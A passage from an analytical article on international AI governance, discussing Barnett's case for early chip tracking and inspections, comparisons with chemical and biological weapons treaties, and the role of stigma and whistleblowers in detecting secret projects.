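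Inspectors would have to act before a dangerous model existed, because a few chips could run it afterwards. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett worries that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. A government can reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, but chips that had spread around the world would be difficult to gather up, and it would be almost impossible to make people forget a more efficient training method or to recall a dangerous model. Nobody knows when it will be too late. He wants governments to start tracking chips now and to exchange information about their data centres, neither of which would stop anyone from developing AI. He works for MIRI, so he has a reason to stress the urgency. But a government that wanted only to slow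 AI, or to enforce safety rules, would need much of the same equipment.

A norm could also prepare the way for inspections, as the one against gas did, but 68 years passed between the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors more than fifty years after governments began signing it, and the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001. A norm can also let governments feel that they have already dealt with the problem. If Barnett is right about how little time is left, campaigners should ask for inspections while they try to make superintelligence shameful.

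Stigma can in turn help inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, they would rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers as well as on monitoring chips, and a researcher who thinks a project is shameful is more likely to report it. Barnett adds that so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more AI research, because a secret project will need fewer people who might expose it, as Pasechnik did.
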